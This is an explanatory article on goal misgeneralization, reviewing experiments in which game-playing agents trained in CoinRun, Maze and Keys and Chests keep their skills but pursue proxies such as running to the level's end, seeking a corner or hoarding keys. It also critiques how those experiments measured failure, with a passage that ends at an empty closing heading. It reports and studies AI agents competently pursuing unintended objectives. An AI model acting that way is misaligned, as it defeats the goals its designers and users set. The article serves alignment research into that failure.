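# Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun-style agents: what moving the reward reveals

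## CoinRun, its agents and the coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system, outside the conditions of its training, keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a computer-controlled character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it elsewhere, the character still ran competently to the end and often missed the coin. Most of the experiments on CoinRun and related maze games date from 2020 to 2023, but the term is still in use. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, define it in much the same way and treat it as part of the wider question of how to predict, from an agent's training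 history, what it will pursue in unfamiliar environments.

### The game

CoinRun is a platform game modeled on *Sonic the Hedgehog* but much simpler. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure how well game-playing programs handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left, and the coin is at the far right. Between them are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms with lava at the bottom, all of them deadly. An episode, meaning one attempt at one level, ends when the character dies or touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Touching the coin gives a fixed reward, and there is no reward for covering ground or staying alive.

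Episodes are usually short. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the company's plain-language account of the game, gives an average of about 100 steps.

The program receives the game as a 64 by 64 pixel color image centered on the character. The image covers only part of the level, so the program has to keep moving right past obstacles for much of a longer level before the coin or the end comes into view.

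CoinRun uses procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are about four billion seeds. The algorithm picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. It doesn't vary the character's starting side or the coin's position at the end of the level. A program trained on thousands of levels has therefore encountered many arrangements of ledges and saws, but always with the coin at the end.

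The layouts vary because a program trained on only a few levels can memorize them. Cobbe and colleagues found that one type of network, after training on 100 levels, finished 99 percent of those levels but only 67 percent of new ones. After training on 16,000 levels, it finished about 98 percent of both.

A year later CoinRun became the first game in Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The aim of the game stayed the same. The original version showed the character's horizontal and vertical speed through the shades of two small squares in the top left corner of the image. The Procgen version leaves them out, so a single image no longer shows how fast the character is moving. This difference matters when comparing experiments. Cobbe and colleagues considered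 the Procgen version significantly more difficult.

### How a program learns to play

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts and sometimes receives a reward, and a training procedure adjusts it so that it collects more reward in future. A CoinRun agent receives images and, at the end of a successful episode, a reward. Nobody tells it that the yellow disc is a coin or that collecting the coin is the goal of the game.

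The agents in these experiments are neural networks with two kinds of output. The policy, or actor, gives a probability for each available action, such as moving right or jumping, and the agent samples its next move from these probabilities. The value function, or critic, estimates the reward still to come from the current screen, counting later rewards slightly less. With the usual discount of 0.999 per step, a coin worth 10 points counts as about 9.0 when it is 100 steps away and about 6.1 when it is 500 steps away. Since the coin is the only reward, the value function in effect estimates the agent's chance of finishing the level, discounted for the time it will take.

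Both CoinRun networks were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between playing with the current policy and updating the network. The updates make actions more probable if they led to better results than the value function had predicted, and less probable if they led to worse ones. A clipping rule removes the incentive to shift these probabilities very far in one round. The same updates train the value function by reducing the squared difference between its estimates and target values computed from the play.

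The value function shapes the policy during training but does not choose actions. The two outputs can also diverge, because each learns from its own error signal. PPO does not isolate the cause of a reward. If a coin, a wall and a long run to the right all precede every reward, PPO can strengthen the network's response to any of them.

### Objectives, proxies and two ways to fail

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, which first circulated in 2021 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022. In the paper, the intended objective is what the agent is rewarded for in training, which in CoinRun is touching the coin. The behavioral objective is what the agent's behavior appears to optimize, which might be touching the coin or reaching the right-hand end of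 the level.

The right-hand end is a proxy, something that goes with the reward in training but can be separated from it. Other proxies fit the same behavior. One is "go to the wall", since the coin in the training levels sits next to a wall, and another is "keep moving right".

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in new conditions earns little reward because it competently pursues a behavioral objective other than the intended one. An example is an agent that jumps every chasm, dodges every enemy, passes a coin within easy reach and arrives at the far wall. In a capability failure, the agent instead dies, gets stuck or moves at random. Langosco and colleagues illustrated this in their ICML slides with a CoinRun agent whose images they had corrupted by changing the contrast. An agent that can't make out the saws will run into them whatever its objective.

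Langosco and colleagues also formalized the distinction by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through the environment. The first is that the agent was pursuing a goal. To calculate the path's probability under this explanation, they multiply the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability that an agent pursuing it would take this path, then add up the results. The second is that the agent was a "device", a fixed rule for turning observations into actions, and they calculate the same sum over possible rules. A policy has undergone goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and the observed paths are more probable on average under the goal-directed explanation. The calculation needs a sensible prior over objectives and soon becomes intractable in large environments. The team carried it out in a small grid world, but for CoinRun they relied on a plausible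 interpretation of the agent's behavior.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), whose term Langosco's team adopted, gives a broader definition. It covers any learning system, but requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting. If the coin were moved onto a ledge that the agent had never learned to climb, and the agent ran on to the end of the level, this would be a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also state that their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire it. The term describes what an agent does and leaves open how its network produces that behavior.

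CoinRun rewards the agent if and only if it collects the coin, so the agent's failure doesn't come from a mistake in the reward. If a designer had rewarded every step to the right and the agent had then skipped coins, the reward would be at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the game to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correctly specified reward.

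Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for an agent to learn a proxy, such as reaching the end of the level, instead of the intended objective. Training has to be varied enough to produce robust skills, and the proxy has to track the reward in training but diverge from it later. Neither guarantees that the agent will learn the proxy. That depends largely on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to arrive at some solutions more readily than others. An agent may learn a proxy because it rests on simpler features than the intended objective or provides feedback more often.

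### Two CoinRun networks

The experiments on CoinRun involve two main networks, and results from one may not hold for the other. Jacob Hilton, a co-author of Procgen, and four colleagues trained one of them to study its internals, and published their work in 2020. They started from the design of IMPALA, an earlier reinforcement learning system, and reduced it to five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer passes small filters over the image and produces a grid for each filter, called a channel, whose values show how strongly each region matches that filter. The team also removed the residual connections, which let information skip layers. They found features in this network that respond to coins.

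Langosco and colleagues wanted to see what an agent would do once the coin had moved. They kept the residual connections and used a larger network, also in the IMPALA style. The policy and the value function shared one stack of convolutional layers. Each training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

| | Five-layer network (2020) | Residual network (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the game | Original CoinRun | Procgen CoinRun, hard setting |
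| Speed visible in the image | Yes | No |
| Training levels | A newly generated level each time | 100,000 levels |
| Length of training | About 2 billion steps | 200 million steps |
| Convolutional part | Five layers, no residual connections | Larger, with residual connections |
| Memory of earlier images | None | None |
| Available actions | 9 | 15 |

Neither network has any memory, so each chooses its action from the current image alone. The residual network therefore lacks information about its speed that Cobbe and colleagues consider necessary for optimal play. Some of its deaths may result from this missing information, and those deaths are poor evidence about its objective.

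### Why ordinary levels cannot settle the question

Both networks learned to play ordinary levels well, and the five-layer network failed about 1 level in 200. Such a record does not establish that an agent has learned to go for the coin, even if the agent also succeeds on levels it has never seen.

Unseen levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so they test whether the agent can handle a new layout, but the coin is still at the end of each one. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the end of the level will both run right, avoid the hazards and touch the coin. The episode then stops, so we can't see whether the agent would have continued past the coin. If both explanations predict the same behavior on every level, success on any number of levels is not evidence for one over the other.

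In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally, because doing so already earns the maximum reward. Ordinary CoinRun levels are non-distinguishing when the true goal is the coin and the proxy is the right-hand end of the level. More training on them can make the agent faster and better at avoiding hazards, but it cannot penalize the agent for running to the end.

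An agent may not need to see the coin to score well in CoinRun. For the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its observations masked to find out what score is trivially achievable in each game. In CoinRun, this policy scored 5 out of a possible 10. Since each coin is worth 10 points, it collected the coin in about half its levels without seeing anything. The other half of the score requires sight, but seeing the saws and chasms might be enough.

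Decorrelation can separate the two accounts. It means changing the environment so that two features that always occurred together in training occur separately. In CoinRun, that means putting the coin somewhere other than the end of the level. This can produce a distinguishing level, in which pursuing the proxy earns less reward than pursuing the intended objective. Moving the coin does not guarantee this difference for every agent on every run. The formal definition by Abdel Sadek and colleagues requires only that some policy optimal for the proxy falls short, since another may collect the reward by accident. For example, an agent that ignores coins will still collect one placed in the middle of the only path to the end.

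## Moving the coin: the test, its scoring and its results

Langosco and colleagues built their test by changing only the coin's position in CoinRun. They first described it in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an early version of their paper. At the time, they called goal misgeneralization an "objective robustness failure".

### The procedure

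The team carried out the test in four steps:

1. They trained an agent on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. They generated test levels with the coin at a random location that the character could reach.
3. They ran the trained agent on these levels without training it any further.
4. They recorded how each run ended.

The coin has to be reachable because missing an unreachable coin wouldn't be evidence about the agent's objective. Training also has to stop before the test. The reward on the test levels distinguishes the coin from the end of the level, so further training with PPO would begin to correct the agent, and the test would no longer measure what the agent had learned on ordinary levels.

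A run on a test level can end in three ways:

- The agent touches the coin and receives the reward.
- The agent reaches the end of the level without the coin. Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization.
- The agent dies or gets stuck, and so reaches neither. They count this as a capability failure.

The second outcome is possible only because, once the coin has moved, nothing at the end wall stops the episode. In videos Shah and colleagues published of their own version of the test, the agent dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end, and stays there without reward until time runs out.

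Langosco's team found that the agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, and they saw the same behavior across ten training runs with different random starting conditions (seeds). The agent did collect some coins. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a post by the project's two lead researchers, reports that it ignored the coin unless it happened to run or jump into it along the way. The post adds that the five-layer network from 2020 behaved the same way when the coin was moved.

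In 2021, the researchers described the behavioral objective as reaching the far right end of the level, but in the ICML paper they described it as moving right. They acknowledged that heading for the wall might also fit the same runs.

### Which levels the failure rates come from

Langosco and colleagues plotted two failure rates, measured on different sets of levels, on one graph. They measured capability failure on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal misgeneralization on the test levels, where its position is random. The ICML paper states this explicitly, whereas the 2021 version presented both as outcomes on the test levels.

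The two rates therefore can't be treated as shares of the same set of runs. Let *c* be the share of test runs that end with the coin, *e* the share that reach the end without it, and *d* the share that end in death or with the agent stuck. Then

*c* + *e* + *d* = 1.

The graph shows *e* and a capability failure rate from other levels. That failure rate may differ from *d*, so subtracting it and *e* from 100 percent does not give the coin rate.

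One reason to measure skill on ordinary levels is that the risk of dying on a test level depends partly on where the agent is going. An agent that takes a coin in the middle of the level finishes there, while an agent that passes the coin still has to get past every hazard between it and the far wall. Two equally skilled agents could therefore have different death rates only because they pursue different things. Ordinary levels remove that difference, since both agents have to cross the whole level. However, a coin in an unfamiliar place might itself disrupt the agent's play, and ordinary levels would not reveal this.

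The sorting also loses some information about the agent's objective. If an agent jumps over the coin and dies on a buzzsaw two screens later, the run counts as a capability failure. The rate *e* therefore understates how often the agent leaves a coin behind.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a fuller set of checks in their 2025 experiments on maze-like games, to show that a low score came from pursuing the proxy and not from incompetence. They also scored each agent on non-distinguishing levels and measured how well it achieved the proxy goal on the distinguishing ones. They never used the proxy score in training. An agent that scores low on the true goal and high on the proxy in the same levels has clearly kept its skills there. The CoinRun equivalent of the proxy score is *e*, but touching the coin by accident ends the run before the agent can reach the wall.

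### Coins collected by accident

The share of levels in which an agent gets the coin is, on its own, weak evidence of the agent's objective. Suppose two agents each collect the coin in 59 of 100 levels. One misses the other 41 coins because it runs past them to the end wall. The other heads for every coin but dies on the way to 41 of them. Their coin rates are identical, although only the first agent has a problem with its objective.

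An agent that runs right will hit many coins without seeking them. On its way to the end, it crosses every horizontal position where the coin could be, and it touches the coin if it passes at the right height. A moved coin is also usually closer to the start than the end wall is, so the agent faces fewer hazards before reaching it. A clumsy agent may reach a coin in the middle of a level it could not have finished.

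To judge a coin rate, we need to know how many coins an agent would collect if the coin had no influence on it. Langosco and colleagues estimated this with an invisible coin. The coin is still at its random location, and the agent can still run into it but plays as if it could not see it. They found that the ordinary trained agent had a somewhat lower rate of goal misgeneralization than this baseline.

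The agent may have been weakly attracted to the coin. PPO can strengthen a response to anything that regularly precedes the reward, so an agent could have learned mainly to go right and also, to a small degree, to move toward a nearby coin.

However, the difference could have other explanations. Seeing a coin in an odd place might change the agent's jumps without drawing it toward the coin, and some of those jumps would hit the coin by chance. The agent might also die or get stuck more often when a misplaced coin is visible. That would lower *e* even if the agent collected no more coins, because *e* falls whenever *c* or *d* rises.

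How the team scored the baseline could also matter. They describe it as the rate at which an invisible coin would be captured, but that description doesn't specify how they treated runs in which the agent died. If the baseline counts every run without a capture as a failure, while the trained agent's rate includes only runs that reached the end, the baseline failure rate will be higher even if seeing the coin makes no difference. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that the agent is attracted to the coin.

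Shah and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in their 2022 replication. They trained agents with the coin at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin at other positions, once visible and once invisible. They placed the coin at a horizontal position chosen in steps of 10 percent of the level's length and let it drop onto something solid. The coin is the only source of reward, so comparing average rewards, as they did, amounts to comparing how often agents got the coin. They evaluated each agent on 1,000 episodes and averaged over ten training runs.

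Shah and colleagues' agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coins were visible or invisible. If it had sought out coins to any great extent, hiding them would have lowered its reward. They concluded that the agent got its coins by randomly hitting them on the way to the end rather than by navigating toward them.

Unlike Langosco's agent, theirs learned through the V-MPO algorithm and had a memory component. The replication so supports the main result for a second kind of agent, but it can't rule out that Langosco's agent responded slightly to coins.

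### A policy that only moves right

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a different baseline in their paper *CoinRun*. They trained a standard agent to Langosco's specifications and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them.

A simple policy written for comparison picks at random from three moves: right, right with a jump, and right and down. It doesn't learn or use the image. It got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, only 3.63 percentage points less than an agent trained for 200 million steps.

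With 50,000 levels, the sampling error of each rate is about 0.2 percentage points, so the random choice of levels does not explain the gap. But Armstrong and colleagues describe a single standard agent, and their figures don't show how much the rate would vary if they retrained it.

The 3.63 points also measure something different from the gap between visible and invisible coins. An agent that can't see the coin still has everything it has learned about saws, chasms and monsters, so the difference in coin rates isolates the effect of seeing the coin. The scripted policy cannot see anything, so it runs into hazards that the trained agent avoids. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of seeing the coin with the effect of general skill.

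Armstrong and colleagues consider it plausible that skill explains the whole 3.63 points, since the standard agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. But 3.63 points is not a firm upper limit on the agent's attraction to coins, because the scripted policy jumps at random and may hit coins that a more efficient runner would miss. In that case, the trained agent's skill would gain it some coins and lose it others, and 3.63 points would be the net result.

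Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ considerably from those on Langosco's graph. One of the earlier paper's authors confirmed to them that Langosco's team had used a different baseline, and considered the new scoring method reasonable. The two sets of figures should not be compared directly, because Langosco's graph shows failure rates and Armstrong's percentages are success rates.

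The scripted policy chooses at random among three moves that all go right, so it shows how far a player can get on moved-coin levels just by going right. In *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI* (Kahn, 2023), the business magazine *Fortune* gave a wrong impression of this baseline by reporting that the standard agent did only about 4 percent better than an agent performing random actions. An agent choosing at random from every action in the game would spend much of its time moving left or standing still, and the standard agent had learned a great deal compared with such an agent.

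### ACE and the choice between two rewards

Armstrong's experiment tested a remedy called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). ACE is proprietary to Aligned AI, an Oxford company founded by Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, who both co-wrote the paper. Kahn reported in September 2023 that a patent was pending.

The ACE agent first trained on ordinary levels, which supplied examples of situations with and without a reward. Each example consisted of the two most recent images, to show the character's motion, and a gray bar whose shade indicated the action. The agent then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. It went mainly right and stored the images from the first 50 steps of each level.

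ACE compared the new images with the old examples and produced two candidate reward functions. Both fitted the ordinary levels but differed on the new ones. One gave a high value to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

A person then looked at two images, one typical of a high score under each candidate, and picked the one that showed the intended result. This choice provided one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" agent that skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates.

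| Agent | Levels with coin collected | Points above the move-right policy | Points above the standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted move-right policy | 55.50% | 0 | −3.63 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 0 |
| Prudent ACE agent, no human choice | 65.42% | 9.92 | 6.29 |
| ACE agent, after human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 | 12.57 |

Armstrong and colleagues call the final result a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. This figure is the ACE agent's margin over the baseline (16.20) divided by the standard agent's margin (3.63), which is about 4.5. But the ACE agent collected only about 21 percent more coins than the standard agent.

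The four-fold figure depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the standard agent would collect an invisible coin in, for example, 58 percent of levels, its excess would shrink to 1.13 points and the ACE agent's would be 13.70, a ratio of about 12. If seeing the coin made no difference to the standard agent, its excess would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. The difference between the two agents is 12.57 points whatever the baseline, so it better summarizes what ACE added.

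The 12.57-point gain is good evidence that ACE changed the agent's behavior in the intended direction. The comparison was unequal, however, because only the ACE agent had explored and trained on levels with moved coins. This extra training lasted just 0.05 percent of the standard agent's 200 million steps, so general practice probably explains little of the gain. Giving a standard agent the same extra steps, with a reward for reaching the right-hand end, would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra training itself.

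A person had to identify which of the two rewards the designers intended, because neither the ordinary levels nor the unrewarded ones could show this. ACE found two candidates that differed in a relevant way, so the person had to answer only one simple question. Kahn's article credits ACE with the 72 percent result and describes an algorithm that tests which objective best fits the new data, but it doesn't mention the human choice. In the paper, Armstrong and colleagues say that getting the agent to choose for itself is for later work.

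The prudent agent gained 6.29 points over the standard agent without any human choice. It didn't have to identify the intended objective, because a policy that collects the coin and also reaches the end does well under both candidate objectives. This policy is sensible if the two goals are compatible, but where one excludes the other, as in CoinRun when touching the coin ends the level, averaging can only produce a compromise.

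The paper's full title refers to solving goal misgeneralization, but its results do not support that claim. The ACE agent still failed to get the coin in 28.30 percent of levels, and Armstrong and colleagues do not separate these failures into deaths, runs in which the agent got stuck and runs to the end wall. They also do not compare ACE with an agent trained on moved coins with the true reward. That comparison would show how many of the remaining failures come from the difficulty of the game.

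The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine how it arrives at its two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE uses diversification, in which researchers train several models that all fit the same data, penalize them for relying on the same features or making the same predictions, and then choose among them. Their paper cites published methods of this kind but does not give enough detail for another team to rebuild ACE.

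### What a single run adds to a rate

A coin rate of 59.13 percent is equally consistent with an agent that seeks coins but often dies and one that goes right and often reaches the coin by chance. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also looked at individual runs. In one of them, the standard agent has reached the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it, while the coin is visible on the ground to its left.

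An agent can miss the coin for reasons unrelated to its goal, but several of these don't apply to this run. The agent survived the level, so a lack of skill with hazards didn't stop it. It had enough time, since a typical run takes only a small part of the step limit. The coin was also on the screen, which matters because the agent has no memory. If the coin had been out of view, the agent's failure to turn back would be much weaker evidence.

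The coin was also within reach. In the same situation, the ACE agent went back and collected it.

If the standard agent had never learned to go left for anything, its failure would still be one of skill. However, Shah and colleagues, in an example about an assistant that books flights, treat a system's capabilities as whatever one can get it to do with quick tuning. By that standard, the ACE agent's 100,000 additional steps suggest that the standard agent could have learned the skill quickly.

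A single run can't show how common the behavior is, and researchers usually publish the clearest examples. Shah and colleagues label their main CoinRun videos as cherry-picked and provide randomly selected ones alongside, so viewers can check whether the clear cases are typical. It is best to use a rate measured against a suitable baseline together with runs chosen at random.

Another of Armstrong's examples is harder to classify. The coin is near a group of monsters. The standard agent stays on the left and never approaches them, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin and finishes the level before the monsters get near. Under Langosco's categories, the standard agent's run is a capability failure because the agent got stuck. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's objective is responsible. To reach the right-hand end, it would have to get past the monsters, whereas an agent seeking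 the coin only has to touch it. If they are right, some runs that look like capability failures happen because the agent is pursuing the wrong objective.

Later work has examined where in a level the agent's behavior becomes uncertain. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a standard CoinRun agent could hand control to an expert, a second agent trained on moved coins. One set of rules handed over control whenever the first agent's action probabilities showed high uncertainty, for example when even its most probable action had a low probability. Each experiment used 1,000 levels.

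Help under these rules raised the agent's reward, but almost any expert intervention would have done so, and asking at random moments worked significantly better. The location of the requests is more informative, since the agent asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it came to the coin in the middle of the level. Both situations were new to it, but only the wall without a coin made it markedly less certain what to do.

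Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on moved-coin levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the raw image and called on the expert in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the activations of the standard agent's second-to-last layer. It called on the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1 percent of steps) than when it was absent (13.4 percent), and tended to call on it near ledges.

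The second controller found a good strategy that made no use of the coin. The team inferred from this that the standard agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Such an agent would collect visible and invisible coins at the same rate, much as Shah's agent did. But the layer may still have held information about the coin that the controller didn't use, and earlier layers may have held more.

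## Moving cheese, and setting color against shape

Moving the coin separates an object from its usual place. Langosco and colleagues did the same in a maze, then built one test that separates the number of keys from the number of chests and another that separates an object's color from its shape. All three tests use games adapted from Procgen, with the same type of network and training method as in CoinRun.

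| Test | What went together in training | What changed in testing | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | The cheese and the top-right corner | The cheese could be anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Keys and Chests | One more key and one more chest opened | Keys outnumbered chests | Went on collecting keys |
| Maze with a line | Yellow color and the shape of a line | One object was yellow, the other was a line | Usually went to the yellow object |

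### Cheese in the top-right corner

In Procgen's Maze game, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese, which is normally at a random spot. Langosco's team trained an agent on an altered version in which the cheese was always in the top-right corner, then tested it on the original game, whereas in CoinRun they had altered the test instead. The agent ignored the cheese in its new places and went to the corner. Results on the original game improved when the team let the training cheese appear in a wider area, so the network could have learned the intended objective.

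The idea came from a maze experiment that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2019. In his proposal, an agent trains on mazes with a green arrow at the exit and is then placed in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The designers wanted the agent to reach the exit, so the arrow was the proxy. In Langosco's version, the object is the intended objective and the location is the proxy. Ordinary training levels look the same in either case, and only the designers' intention determines which is the proxy.

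The corner test gives better evidence of competent pursuit than CoinRun, where a policy that only moves right does nearly as well on moved-coin levels as a trained agent. The route to a maze's top-right corner often leads left or down for a while, so an agent that only pressed up and right would soon get stuck and could not reach the corner in one unfamiliar maze after another. It is also easier to rule out the agent reaching the cheese by accident. The mazes have exactly one route between any two squares, so an agent on its way to the corner will touch the cheese by chance only if the cheese lies on that route. However, the agent's behavior is less uniform than this first test suggests. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), describes mazes in which a similar agent does go to the cheese.

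### More keys than chests

Matthew Barnett proposed the maze game Keys and Chests in 2019, and Langosco's team built it from Heist, another Procgen game. The agent picks up a key by walking over it but gets no reward for doing so. If it walks over a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent receives a reward.

Opening a chest uses up a key, so in a level with *K* keys and *C* chests, the agent can open at most min(*K*, *C*) chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so each key let the agent open one more chest. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so any key after the first *C* was useless. In a test level with eight keys and four chests, for example, the agent gains nothing by collecting a fifth key.

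This test changes only the ratio of keys to chests, and therefore the value of an extra key. In both versions, the keys and chests are scattered through the maze, look the same and follow the same rules.

The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioral objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The description has to include chests because an agent that never visited one would have earned nothing in training. Collecting keys is therefore a weaker proxy than reaching the corner or the end of the level, which both matched the reward perfectly in training.

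How much reward the agent lost depends on what it did next. In a comment on the 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi suggested that the objective might be to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. An agent with that objective would lose little reward. At the training discount of 0.999 per step, a 50-step detour lowers the value of the last chest by about 5 percent. But the agent occasionally left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen. The rules for scoring CoinRun would classify this as getting stuck, and so as a capability failure, but the fact that the agent got stuck on pictures of keys supports the view that keys attract it.

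Barnett had suggested comparing the trained agent with two scripted ones, one playing optimally for keys and the other for chests. This would have given a scale for measuring how strongly the agent pursued keys. Langosco's team instead showed example runs and reported that the average reward was much lower in the test version than in training. That drop is hard to interpret without knowing how many chests the agent could have opened in each version.

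### A yellow gem or a red line

For their other maze test, Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line during training and placed it randomly in each maze, so its location could not serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the color or the shape of its old target, but not both. Excluding mazes where the only path to the gem went through the red line, the agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102).

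Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on what the designers wanted. Training rewarded the agent for collecting yellow lines, which doesn't settle whether a yellow gem or a red line is the better substitute. Langosco's team call the result goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designers meant the agent to collect lines.

The 2021 forum post describes a test with different objects, in which an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. In both accounts, the agent favored color over shape, but neither mentions the other's objects, so they may not be two independent results.

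### The same training with a different random seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this preference by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes. They began with the original code, which draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, this leaves a square only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, they found that the shrinking erased the line completely about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time.

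This weakens the 89 percent figure. An agent with no preference might go to whichever object it can see and choose at random when it can see both or neither. With the gem visible in 80 percent of mazes and the line in 50 percent, that agent would reach the gem first in about 65 percent of mazes. The original result is still well above that, but 65 percent is a fairer baseline than 50.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler game. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares and had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colors and ended the episode when the agent touched either one. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains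 on.

They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured capability by episode length. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random needed about 96. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. To estimate how often an agent reaches an object by accident, they also ran an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so they treated a rate of 80 percent as a full preference.

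Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, though several capable agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. All of the agents had gone through the same training procedure on the same task.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by the way computers store color. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so a yellow line appears in the red grid and again in the green one. An agent can learn to find the line through either, and nothing in training favors one over the other. On a black background, the test objects would then look like this:

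| Grid the agent relies on | Yellow gem against red line | Yellow gem against green line |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both are visible, and the line has the familiar shape | Only the gem is visible |
| Green | Only the gem is visible | Both are visible, and the line has the familiar shape |

An agent that relies on the green grid would appear to prefer color in one test and shape in the other.

The first 100 agents had trained on textured backgrounds, and they rarely chose the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textures were uneven across the three grids. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines were much more similar. When choosing between a red and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

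If an agent picks the green line over the red one because it relies on the green grid, it should also pick the yellow gem over the red line. Across agents, the two preferences were correlated, but less closely than the researchers had expected. The R² was 0.56, meaning that one preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the other. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which is hard to explain unless it had learned something about shape. Another 100 agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one grid and so should have left no arbitrary choice between grids. Faced with a yellow line and a red gem, they still split about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for this. Reliance on one grid probably accounts for much of the color preference, but not all of it.

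### How many agents a claim needs

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare behavior. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent capably and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. The researchers estimated from cases like these that about 1 agent in 500 is an outlier.

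That rate is rough, because a single case among 512 agents is compatible with a true frequency as high as 1 percent. With so many measurements, some agent is also likely to be extreme on one of them. But each preference was measured over 1,000 levels, so a strong one isn't due to which mazes happened to come up.

Testing on more levels does not make up for having few trained agents. The results from the 102 mazes in the color test don't show how another training run would turn out, and neither do Armstrong's results from testing a single standard agent on 50,000 levels.

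Repeating the training a few times can reveal common exceptions but will probably miss rare ones. If one training run in ten would turn out differently, ten runs will still all have the same result about 35 percent of the time. If the exception is 1 in 500, they will all have the same result 98 percent of the time. Langosco's ten CoinRun agents are therefore good evidence that this training usually produces agents that ignore the coin, but weak evidence that it always does.

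Agreement between seeds can also mislead researchers about why agents behave as they do. Langosco's team found the same preference for the yellow gem across several seeds, which looks like a general preference for color. Their agents would probably have disagreed if the test had used a green line instead of a red one. To learn what a group of agents prefers, researchers need to vary the test objects as well as the seeds.

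### Why one proxy wins

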